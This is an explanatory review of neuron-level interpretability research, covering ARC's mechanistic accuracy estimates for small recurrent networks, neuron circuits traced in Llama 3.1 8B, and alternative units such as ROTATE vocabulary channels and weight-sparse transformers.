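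ARC's proof covers every case by splitting the plane of pairs (x_0, x_1) into six regions according to which neurons are active at each step. In each region, the second position's logit minus the first's equals a_0x_0 − a_1x_1 for positive coefficients a_0 and a_1. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The other two contain the line x_0 = x_1, and there the coefficients have to be equal. In the trained network they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048.

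This small mismatch tilts the boundary between the two answers slightly away from the true line. The slivers between the two lines cover 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions in the plane, or about 1 in 13,000. ARC tests the network on independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction equally likely, so this fraction is also the predicted error rate, and it is very close to the measured one. The formulas for two neurons therefore predict how often the network fails as well as what it usually does.

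### An estimate that has to compete with sampling

ARC has made this kind of calculation a general standard. It considers an explanation of a trained network to be a mechanistic estimate of the network's loss, meaning one deduced from the network's structure rather than inferred from examples of its behaviour. For these networks, ARC estimates accuracy instead, because accuracy and loss are closely related.

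The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a fairly clear example. A network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, although a simple argument from the weights suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate would include the 100 observed outputs but keep the average of 0 for the remaining inputs, so with a million possible inputs it would be 0.0001. A higher mechanistic estimate would require a structural reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

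The rule also applies inside the network. A member of ARC writes in a personal overview of the research that one should never assume two neurons are correlated just because they were correlated on 100 samples. By this standard, most measurements in neuron-level research still need an explanation, including the correlations that Gurnee and colleagues used to find universal neurons.

ARC imposes this restriction because sampling, though it usually works well, is impractical for very rare events. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when three conditions hold, and each holds once in a million inputs. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the dangerous behaviour occurs about once in 10¹⁸ inputs, and about three million samples are enough to estimate that rate. Observing the behaviour directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples. ARC hopes eventually to estimate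 the probability of catastrophic behaviour in AI systems that look safe in every test.

A mechanistic estimate can be worthless, such as a guess that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore compares each estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. The 432-parameter network is right on 95.3% of lists, and testing it on 100 random lists gives an estimate that is typically off by about 2 percentage points. Testing it on 10,000 lists reduces the error to about 0.2 points. One run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so to match the 100-list test, a mechanistic method has to come within about 2 points using about 300,000 multiplications. A method could also get a single network right by luck, so ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the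 squared error over many noisy copies.

For the two-neuron network, the mechanistic estimate takes a handful of operations, while a sampler would need tens of thousands of runs to find more than a few errors.

ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. The test adds up, in bits, how unlikely an explanation's findings would be by chance and any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. A check with an even chance of coming out either way counts as one bit. In the two-neuron network, ARC checked ten signs and four magnitudes (14 bits), which coefficient was larger in four regions (4 bits), and that the coefficients were almost equal in the other two (22 bits), for a total of about 40 bits. An explanation is complete if its total is no larger than the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the network. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly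 meets this condition, because training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal.

Neither test requires an explanation that a person could read. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network may be as big and as incomprehensible as the network itself, because it is meant to be read by an algorithm. A neuron description that fails ARC's tests can still be worth having, since people can know many true and useful things about a network without being able to estimate the network's accuracy. But the tests make it much harder to overlook a gap, because an explanation that leaves out something important will usually give the wrong number.

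### From four neurons to sixteen

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impossible. Two neurons over two steps have four on/off states and 16 conceivable combinations, of which only six occur. Sixteen neurons over ten steps have 160 on/off states and up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) combinations. Many of these can't occur either, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

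The four-neuron network has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. It is already too deep for a check of every region to count as a good explanation. ARC found approximate symmetries in the weights, which reduced the number of separate calculations. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, one of which took less computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure of this than for the two-neuron network. ARC also used the analysis to build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

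The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and takes ten numbers as input. ARC looked for groups of neurons that receive almost nothing from the others, and began with neurons 2 and 4. Neuron 2's new activation is approximately the sum of the two neurons' previous activations. Neuron 4's is approximately the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. Together they track the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number (or zero if all the earlier numbers were negative), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it.

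Neurons 6 and 7 read from this pair. Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls short of the maximum so far. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the previous number out of the maximum. With exact weights, the list 3, 1, 5, 2 would produce these activations:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
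| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

After the last number, 2, neuron 7 shows that this number is 3 below the maximum, 5. Neuron 6 shows that it is only 1 below the maximum when the number before it is left out. That earlier number must therefore be the 5, and the largest of the others is 3. A maximum that leaves out one position is useful for this task because it is lower than the overall maximum only when that position holds the largest number, and it then equals the second-largest. Neuron 1 computes another such maximum, leaving out the number two places back.

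ARC extended the idea into a handmade network in which 22 neurons compute all ten of the leave-one-out maxima. It is 99% accurate, which is better than the trained network. This shows only that the method can solve the task. ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to neurons in the handmade one. The formulas cover five neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that don't separate into small groups. Even for the five, the weights are only close to +1, −1 and 0, and the resulting errors grow as the formulas get more complex. ARC has not worked out how large these errors become. It therefore has no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy, and it calls finding one a formidable research challenge.

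### Two readers' attempts

Two readers of ARC's post tried to explain the 432-parameter network themselves. Their results come from forum comments and shared notebooks and have not been peer reviewed.

One reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and fitted a formula to the input that each receives from the network's previous state:

input ≈ a(δ) · M + b(δ) · max(S, 0)

M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is how long ago the largest appeared. Each neuron has its own coefficients a and b, which change with δ. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance, although the figure is closer to 95% for some subsets.

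ARC's approximate weights explain why such a formula should work for at least three of these neurons. The input to neuron 6 is the maximum of all the numbers except the latest. If the latest number is the largest, this input equals the second-largest, so a is 0 and b is 1. Otherwise it equals the largest, so a is 1 and b is 0. For neuron 1, the switch happens one step later, and neuron 7 always receives the largest.

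This is a much better neuron-level model than a label because it predicts a definite value for any list. But it doesn't explain the network, as the reader acknowledged. The reader had not examined most of the other neurons, could only partly explain how the weights produce the pattern, and didn't know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position, which it has to output.

Even an R² of 0.992 leaves 0.8% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is √0.008, or about 9% of the activation's standard deviation. An error of that size is harmless when the second- and third-largest numbers in a list are far apart, but it could change the answer when they are close, and R² does not distinguish between these cases. The network is recurrent, so an error at one step also affects later steps. The reader also fitted the coefficients to observed activations, so the formula may not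 hold on untested lists.

The second reader, Keane, tried to cover all 16 neurons. He sorted most of them into comparators, "wave" neurons and "bridge" neurons, and treated neurons 2, 4 and 9 as special cases. He found that neuron 7 makes a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum, which agrees with ARC's formula. Almost every ablation greatly reduced accuracy, so the neurons outside the formulas must matter too.

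Keane also found that the network works differently depending on the order of the two largest numbers. When the largest comes first, each gap between the two produces its own pattern of comparators switching off. When the largest comes second, it switches off all the comparators. Once we know which neurons are active at each step, the remaining steps are linear, and we can multiply them into a single matrix for each pair of positions, giving 90 matrices in all. The largest eigenvalue of each matrix indicates how strongly the remaining steps can amplify the network's state. It was between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first and between 1.37 and 2.91 when it came second.

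To make these patterns visible, Keane set every number except the two largest to zero. The network's accuracy then rose to 100%, so its errors on ordinary lists depend on the smaller numbers. An account based only on the simplified lists would predict an accuracy of 100% instead of 95.3%. When someone in the discussion asked him to use his argument to estimate the accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights, Keane said he was getting close. His later analysis describes the network's dynamics in more detail but doesn't provide the estimate.

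### Predicting average activations without describing neurons

Mechanistic estimates outperform sampling for one kind of network, but computing them doesn't reveal what any neuron detects. The basic step is to calculate a neuron's average activation from its weights and the distribution of its inputs, without running the network. For example, if a neuron has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two independent standard normal inputs, its weighted sum also follows a standard normal distribution. The average of ReLU over that distribution is 1/√(2π), so the neuron's average activation is about 0.40.

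In deeper layers, the inputs are no longer independent or exactly normal. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes a method that carries an approximate distribution from layer to layer, including its most important departures from a normal one. In MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and random weights, ARC's best algorithms were more accurate than sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. They sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much arithmetic for the same error.

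The method depends on the weights being random. After training, much more complicated relations between neurons can matter, and the algorithm would need some indication of which ones to track. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because reusing the same weights at every step lets structure build up.

ARC has since organised a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the algorithms for random MLPs. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, describes the task as predicting each neuron's expected activation more accurately than a comparable number of sampled runs would. ARC says in the announcement that good methods are hard to design for trained networks, even tiny ones.

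### A handmade network that was partly right

Nobody knows how closely the handmade solution resembles the trained one in the 432-parameter network. In an informal online post, two researchers compared handmade and trained solutions more fully on a simpler task. Given a first name and a last name, a network must classify whether both belong to the same athlete from a list of eight famous ones.

The researchers first designed a network with six neurons, assuming the facts would be in superposition. Each neuron responds to four athletes and computes ReLU(first name + last name − 1), where a name counts as 1 if it belongs to one of those athletes. In effect, each athlete has a three-digit binary code. For each digit, one neuron responds to the four athletes with a 1 and another to the four with a 0, so every athlete activates three neurons. The output is the sum of the activations minus 2.5.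 "Peyton Manning" scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which counts as famous. "Peyton Ruth" activates only the two neurons that Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth share, so it scores −0.5. This design resembles the overlapping codes that Adler and colleagues found in networks trained on logical formulas, and it would need only 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

They then trained a six-neuron network and looked at what its neurons did. A couple followed the design, but others had formed pairs that worked in a way the researchers hadn't anticipated. These neurons give each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score. If Babe is +1, Ruth is −1, Peyton is +2 and Manning is −2, the total is zero only when the names match. One neuron in the pair computes ReLU(total) and the other ReLU(−total), and both push the answer towards "not famous". The first fires for "Peyton Ruth", where the total is 1, and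 the second fires for "Babe Manning", where it is −1.

Neither neuron in such a pair has a sensible description by itself, because detecting a mismatch takes both. The first responds to "Peyton Ruth" but not to "Babe Manning", although both names are equally wrong. Removing the first neuron would make the pair accept every wrong combination with a positive total.

The researchers revised their account and built a second network from a single pair of this kind. Two neurons are enough for any number of athletes, as long as no name appears in more than one pair. The researchers also trained two-neuron networks, using a variant of ReLU that lets through a small part of negative inputs. Training reliably reached the same solution if the initial weights were negative, but otherwise needed extra help to avoid getting stuck.

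The six-neuron network used both mechanisms, and the post doesn't quantify how much each contributed to its accuracy. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that larger networks may need the additive mechanism because it preserves information about which athlete the names refer to, while the pair only outputs an answer. The first design solved the task perfectly but was wrong about most of the neurons, so a handmade network's success is poor evidence of how a trained one works.

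### Scoring descriptions in words

Researchers usually have no formula for a neuron in a larger network, so they describe it in ordinary words, such as "dogs". They can test the description with simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023. A person or model uses only the description to predict the neuron's activation on new inputs, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

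Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, adapted this method to image classifiers. They first showed why a description shouldn't be based only on the images that activate a neuron most. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the effect on accuracy and loss for each of 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31%. In the first layer, the top tenth accounted for just 12%, close to the 10% expected if all images mattered equally.

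The weaker activations can also have a different meaning. One neuron near the end of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Descriptions based on its strongest activations mention only the snow.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. A neuron might have an activation of 2 × P(dog) + 1 × P(pet), where P is the probability that the image contains the concept. Their algorithm estimates these probabilities from image labels or with SigLIP, a model that matches images to text. It then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, as long as each one clearly improves the prediction. A different SigLIP model simulates the activations on held-out images.

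The SigLIP version's average correlation between simulated and real activations ranged from 0.22 to 0.50 across five image classifiers, while the best earlier method scored between 0.05 and 0.23. Because related models wrote and simulated the explanations, shared errors could have raised the scores, but the advantage remained when Oikarinen and Weng used a simulator from another model family.

They also measured how well the simulated activations could replace the real ones. A score of 1 means the replacement leaves the network's loss unchanged on every image, and 0 means it is no better than always using the neuron's average activation. In the last stage of ResNet-50, their method scored 0.07, and no earlier method scored above about 0.02.

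The score of 0.07 is roughly what one should expect from these neurons' correlation of 0.38. A correlation of that size explains only 14% of the variance, so the typical error is still 93% as large as the error from always predicting the average. If the change in loss is proportional to the error in the activation, the score should be 1 − 0.93 = 0.07. By the same calculation, a description would need a correlation of about 0.87 to score 0.5. A description can therefore be clearly better than chance and still be of little use for predicting the neuron's effect on the output.

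Oikarinen and Weng name three possible causes of the low scores: the neurons have no simple explanation, the explanations are poor, or the simulator is poor. They suspect much of the difficulty comes from the neurons themselves. Better models could still raise the scores, and results from 2024 are weak evidence of how well newer ones would do.

Oh and colleagues checked their census by measuring agreement between two describers. This is a weaker test than simulation, because two models can give the same category even when it predicts the activation badly.

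### Simplifying models of biological neurons

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with detailed computer models of single brain cells, which can have thousands of parameters. One doctoral project looked for the simplest rule that would predict when such a model fires, but only for the case where something touches an anaesthetised rat's whisker.

The researchers grouped the cell's incoming signals by how long ago they arrived, how far from the cell body they arrived, and whether they excite or inhibit the cell. They then fitted a weight to each group, added up the weighted signals and subtracted a penalty if the cell had just fired. This rule predicted firing with 97% accuracy. Rules of the same form worked for seven cell models with very different shapes and electrical properties. (How impressive such a figure is depends on how often the cell fires, because always predicting silence is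 97% accurate for a cell that is silent 97% of the time.)

The neuroscientist who described the project suggests, but hasn't tried, using the same approach on language models. This would mean choosing one situation that matters for safety and looking for the simplest rule that predicts behaviour there. A simple and accurate rule is much easier to find for a restricted situation, but it may fail elsewhere. Even rules for biological cells need additional features in more complex situations, such as when an animal actively moves its whiskers.

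## Tracing language-model circuits through neurons

A rule for one restricted situation only has to cover the neurons that matter there, and circuit tracing is a way to find them. Researchers pick a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and look for a small set of components that produces it, along with the connections between them. They first have to decide what counts as a component. Most recent work on language models uses features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or from transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP's output with a larger set of units, few of them active at once. Researchers usually choose these features over neurons because of superposition. If each neuron takes part in many features, a circuit built from neurons should need many of them and be hard to read.

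Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged the first part of this reasoning in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. On a standard grammar test, they found circuits of neurons that were about as small as circuits of SAE features and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. It is harder to determine whether people can understand those circuits.

### Coordinates that aren't neurons

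Earlier circuit comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because their "neuron" baseline used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector rather than the activations of its neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study, each MLP has 14,336 neurons, and their combined output is a vector with 4,096 coordinates.

The output coordinates are a poor choice because the residual stream, unlike the inside of the MLP, has no preferred axes. When Arora and colleagues switched from output coordinates to activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. The activations' scores varied more and included more extreme values, so a few neurons accounted for more of the total effect. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread fairly evenly through the model, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers. Part of the evidence against neurons as circuit components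 therefore came from measuring output coordinates instead of neuron activations.

### What a good circuit has to do

The grammar test uses four sentence templates. Each example pairs two versions of a sentence, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, so the correct verb differs between them.

| Sentence | Next word | Changed sentence | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
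| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

The quantity to explain, m, is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form. Arora and colleagues chose the circuit for each template from 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others. They counted a neuron separately at each token position, so a neuron that matters at both "secretaries" and "cars" appears twice in the circuit.

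To test a circuit C, they replaced every neuron outside it with its average activation and ran the model again. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the intact model and ∅ is the model with all its neurons replaced by their averages. If m is 5 in the intact model, 1 with every neuron averaged and 4.6 with only the circuit working, the faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula but averages the neurons in the circuit and leaves the others alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

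Both measures are necessary because neurons can be redundant. If two neurons can each do the same job, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful. But removing that circuit would do no damage because the other neuron could still do the job, which the completeness score would show.

These scores have two limitations. They use averages over many sentences, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the intact model has an m of 5 on each of two sentences and the circuit gives 4 on one and 6 on the other, faithfulness is still 1. The test also replaces only MLP activations and leaves every attention head working, so the score for a 200-neuron circuit reflects those neurons plus all of the model's attention.

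### Scoring every neuron at once

There are too many possible sets of neurons to test them all, so Arora and colleagues scored each neuron and kept the highest-scoring ones. They first used integrated gradients, as Cao and colleagues did for image classifiers, but started each activation at its value on the changed sentence instead of at zero. If an activation rises from 1 to 3 and the average slope of m along the way is 0.4, the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

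Integrated gradients can be noisy in deep networks, and the study needed ten backward passes to compute them. (A backward pass works back from the output and finds the slope for every neuron at once.) RelP, a method that the researchers developed at the same time as another group, needs only one. It computes slopes in a simplified copy of the model, in which three things stay fixed at their values on the current input:

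- the number by which each normalisation divides the residual stream,
- the factor by which SiLU multiplies its input, and
- the attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones.

The simplified model gives the same output as the original on that input. It is linear except in the gated MLPs, where each neuron still multiplies its gate by its linear input. Because of this multiplication, the scores would count the same effect twice. For the earlier neuron, with a gate input of 2 and a linear input of 3, SiLU's factor is 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each input by its slope gives 2 × (0.88 × 3) = 5.28 for the gate and 3 × (0.88 × 2) = 5.28 for the linear input, which together are twice the activation. An effect that passed through three such MLPs would count eight times. RelP therefore halves the slope at each multiplication, so the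 scores add up to the right total at every layer.

Because RelP keeps so much fixed, it misses some ways a neuron can matter. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied change the model's confidence almost entirely through the final normalisation, so they should get scores close to zero. RelP also leaves out a neuron's effect on where a later attention head attends. These omissions can lead RelP to choose worse neurons, but they can't inflate the reported faithfulness, because the researchers tested the finished circuits in the original model.

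Arora and colleagues tested RelP on a separate benchmark that uses whole attention heads and MLPs as components. They measured error as the distance of a circuit's faithfulness from 1, averaged over circuit sizes. RelP's error was 0.08, the same as the best existing method's, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

### Few neurons, many connections

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP eliminated this difference in size. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. This is a tiny fraction of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 at every token position.

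The SAEs in this comparison came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight features for every coordinate of the vectors they encode. An SAE never reconstructs a vector exactly, so Arora and colleagues made the comparison fairer to SAEs by letting circuits include the reconstruction error as an extra component. Using neurons introduces no such error and doesn't require training a dictionary of features for each model or stage of training.

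Activations also kept their advantage over output coordinates without paired sentences, when the researchers measured each activation from zero instead of from its value on a changed sentence. This matters in practice because most behaviours don't come with such pairs. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons again came close to SAEs.

A circuit also needs connections, and many more of them than neurons. For each pair among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers estimated how much of the output passes from the earlier neuron through the later one. If the later neuron has a score of 0.8 and an activation of 4, of which 1 comes from the earlier neuron, the connection gets a quarter of the score, or 0.2. The best version of this method counted only direct effects of one neuron on another, leaving out routes through other MLPs. It needed about 100,000 connections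 to get above 80% faithfulness.

That is roughly 100 connections for each of the 1,000 neurons, far more than anyone could read, though still far fewer than the number of complete paths, which multiplies with every layer. "Sparse" in the paper's title means that few neurons are enough to reproduce the behaviour, not that each neuron interacts with only a few others. The second kind of sparsity would do more to make a circuit understandable.

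The grammar test is also narrow. Each template fixes the word order, and the model only chooses between two verb forms. A behaviour with more varied inputs may involve different neurons on different inputs, so a single circuit covering all of them could be much larger.

### From Dallas to Austin

To see whether people could make sense of a circuit, Arora and colleagues used a set of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Earlier work at Anthropic had traced how a model answers this kind of question with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers at once. Arora and colleagues instead used neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

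This time they traced the sum of the five highest next-token logits and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum, except for 12 that they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They then read descriptions of these neurons that a language model had written in an earlier project, and picked 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful. The 23 neurons fell into six groups.

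| Group | Neurons | Layers | What some of the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | "capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | "state" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | words ending in "un" |

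Steering a group meant multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. A multiplier of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged, and a negative number flips the sign of their activations. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, when the Texas neurons were suppressed, the model named the capital of a different state.

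Changing a single neuron was enough to make the model answer most of the 50 questions with the state instead of its capital. The neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, is from the "say a capital" group, and its description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on every question. The intervention had the same kind of effect on many questions, which is good evidence that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital.

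The evidence for the six groups is weaker. Arora and colleagues call it striking that they match the groups the Anthropic researchers had found in a different model, but people chose the 23 neurons with those groups already in mind, and the groups leave out the other 234 high-scoring neurons. Some labels also go well beyond the neurons' descriptions. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". These neurons may well contribute to the answer "Austin", but neither represents Dallas or Austin in particular.

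The multiplier for each group was also a choice, and changing almost any influential neurons by a large enough amount might alter the answer. Steering other high-scoring neurons by the same amount would show how specific the effects are to each group.

### The case against neurons

A neuron can be important to a behaviour and still be hard to describe, because it also does other things. Arora and colleagues found clear examples in a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Neuron 12056 in layer 19 activates negatively on English plural subjects, such as "they", and positively on what seem to be plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Neuron 11158 in layer 30 activates positively on the English "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

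In both cases, one can see a connection to grammatical number or person, but the automatic descriptions often miss it. For example, neuron 4140 in layer 17 had positive activations on plural nouns across many languages, which is exactly what the task needs, but the automatic description of those activations was about words for qualities or categories. The circuit was easier to understand as a whole than neuron by neuron. Most of its neurons on the subject and the word after it were in middle layers and related to the number of the noun, while most of those on the word just before the verb were in late layers and related to the number of the verb.

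A stronger objection is that neurons are the wrong units, however they are described. Dey, Taylor and colleagues argued this in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), using AlexNet, an early image classifier. They compared its neurons with principal components, combinations of neurons chosen to capture as much of the variation in a layer's activations as possible. If two neurons always have the same activation, for example, each has half of their total variance, but one component combining them has all of it.

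In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, it took 42 components to account for 80% of the variance, but 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. Dey and colleagues conclude that explanations based on a few neurons are incomplete because the network spreads its representations over many neurons.

The difference is huge, but the comparison was guaranteed to favor principal components, which by definition capture the most variance of any equally large set of perpendicular directions. The numbers show how strongly AlexNet's neurons are correlated, not that the network uses the components as units. Variance also doesn't measure influence on the network's answer, which can depend on a direction that varies little and not on one that varies a lot.

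Dey and colleagues therefore ran two other tests. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. This test measures an effect on the network, but removing a high-variance component also removes more of the activations than removing a neuron does.

The other test, a study with 22 people, doesn't have this problem. For each neuron or component, participants saw two series of images, one ordered from low to high activation and the other with the same images in random order. If people can't tell which is which, they can't have understood what the neuron or component responds to. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer, and the gap was largest in one convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

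These results don't contradict the small circuits in Llama, because the two studies measured different things. Dey and colleagues asked how many units it takes to describe everything a layer does over a wide range of images. Arora and colleagues asked how many it takes to reproduce one choice between two words. A few neurons can settle that choice while most of a layer's activity has to do with something else. (The two papers also use "completeness" differently. For Dey and colleagues, more of it is better.)

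Neurons seem to work about as well as SAE features for finding a small set of places in a model where an intervention changes a particular behaviour, and they need less compute. However, they often aren't good enough for identifying what those places represent, and several research groups have proposed other units that stay closer to the model's own weights than SAEs do.

### Splitting a neuron's weights by vocabulary

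The least drastic change is to keep the neuron and divide its weights into parts that each have one meaning. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) does this with a method named ROTATE. It starts from the familiar step of multiplying a weight vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. A neuron with one clear meaning should have large scores for a few related tokens and scores near zero for the rest.

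Kurtosis measures how strongly a set of numbers has this shape. For numbers z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is the average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴, minus 3. Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 0. If 1% of the tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 95. If 2% score 1, it is about 45.

To check that kurtosis tracks meaning, Avrahamy and colleagues measured it in neurons that earlier researchers had identified as representing single concepts. The typical concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. In another OLMo model, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so it reflects something the model learned.

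Suppose a neuron's output weights are an equal mix of two perpendicular directions, one for words about dogs and one for days of the week, and each gives high scores to 1% of the vocabulary. The mix has a kurtosis of about 45, while either direction alone has about 95. ROTATE looks for such directions as follows:

1. It turns the weight vector w into a new vector v of the same length and adjusts v to minimise −λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w). The first term rewards a high kurtosis and the rest penalises moving away from the original weights, with λ setting the balance. In the example, v might move to the dog direction, which has a cosine of 0.71 with w.
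2. It saves v as a "vocabulary channel" and hides the tokens with the most extreme scores, here the words about dogs.
3. It starts again from w. With the dog words hidden, the search can find the days of the week.

The researchers repeated this 50 times for each weight vector. They tested the results on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each channel, then wrote texts that did and didn't match the description. A channel passed if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on the matching texts. For comparison, the researchers used the SAE features closest in direction to each neuron's weights. The table gives the share that passed, using the better of two methods for describing the SAE features.

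| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SAE features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The channels also covered more of what activates a neuron. Another language model was given a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the right channel description from five. It was right 49 to 60% of the time, compared with 41 to 49% for the better SAE descriptions and 20% for guessing.

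In more than half of the Gemma cases, however, a channel's description failed to predict what activates its neuron. The comparison with SAEs also doesn't settle which unit is better in general. These SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream rather than to divide up a neuron's weights, so it isn't surprising that a method designed to divide up the weights does it better.

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the weights. When they removed the channel that best matched an input, the neuron's activation on that input fell towards zero, but removing a different channel hardly changed it. On the output side, they had the model describe the neuron's output weights in words before and after removing a channel. Removing a channel made its tokens 87 to 90% less frequent in these descriptions, while removing other channels made them slightly more frequent. In a polysemantic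 neuron, removing single channels would allow much finer interventions than switching off the whole neuron.

Combining the channels also gives better descriptions of whole neurons. In Llama, a language model judge preferred the ROTATE descriptions to those Arora and colleagues used 63 to 69% of the time for moderately strong activations (ranked 100th to 500th). ROTATE's advantage over another method, which combines the neuron's most activating texts with its top tokens, nearly disappeared on the strongest activations, where descriptions based on those activations should work best.

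The drawback is that one neuron becomes dozens of units. Running fifty searches for just one of the three weight vectors of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 23 million searches. ROTATE needs no text to find the channels, but the researchers used texts to describe them. The method can find only meanings that line up with words in the vocabulary, and it works best in middle and late layers. Even there, most neurons may do something that a list of tokens doesn't capture, since Oh and colleagues found that only about 8% of neurons in their models change the logits materially.

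### Weights that exist only because neurons are shared

Methods that read a model's weights directly have another problem, which researchers at Anthropic call interference weights. When features share neurons, some connections between them are side effects of the sharing and have no function. Suppose feature A activates neurons 1 and 2, and feature B adds up neurons 2 and 3 and activates only if the total reaches 2. A alone gives B a total of 1, so the weights connect A to B even though A alone never activates B.

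The newline feature described earlier, whose weights wrongly suggest that token position drives it, comes from Anthropic's work on this problem. That example involves learned features, so using features instead of neurons doesn't remove the problem. It may make the problem more visible, because a model that represents many features with few neurons has many accidental connections. Distinguishing these from useful connections requires evidence about which features occur together in text.

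### Taking the weights apart, or training sparse ones

Parameter decomposition replaces the neuron as the basic unit. Researchers, including a group at Goodfire, try to write a network's weights as a sum of simpler components, chosen so that only a few are needed on any one input. A component can include weights from several neurons, and one neuron's weights can belong to several components. These components fit the idea of superposition better than neurons do, and unlike SAE features, they are parts of the network's own weights. The method requires solving another large optimisation problem for each model, and the result needs checking because a network's weights can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways.

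Researchers can also train a network so that its neurons are easier to study. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then cut the model down to the parts it needed for simple hand-made tasks. The remaining neurons often corresponded to natural concepts and had few enough connections for people to follow. Sparse training thus addresses the weakness of the Llama circuits, which needed only 200 neurons but had 100,000 connections between them.

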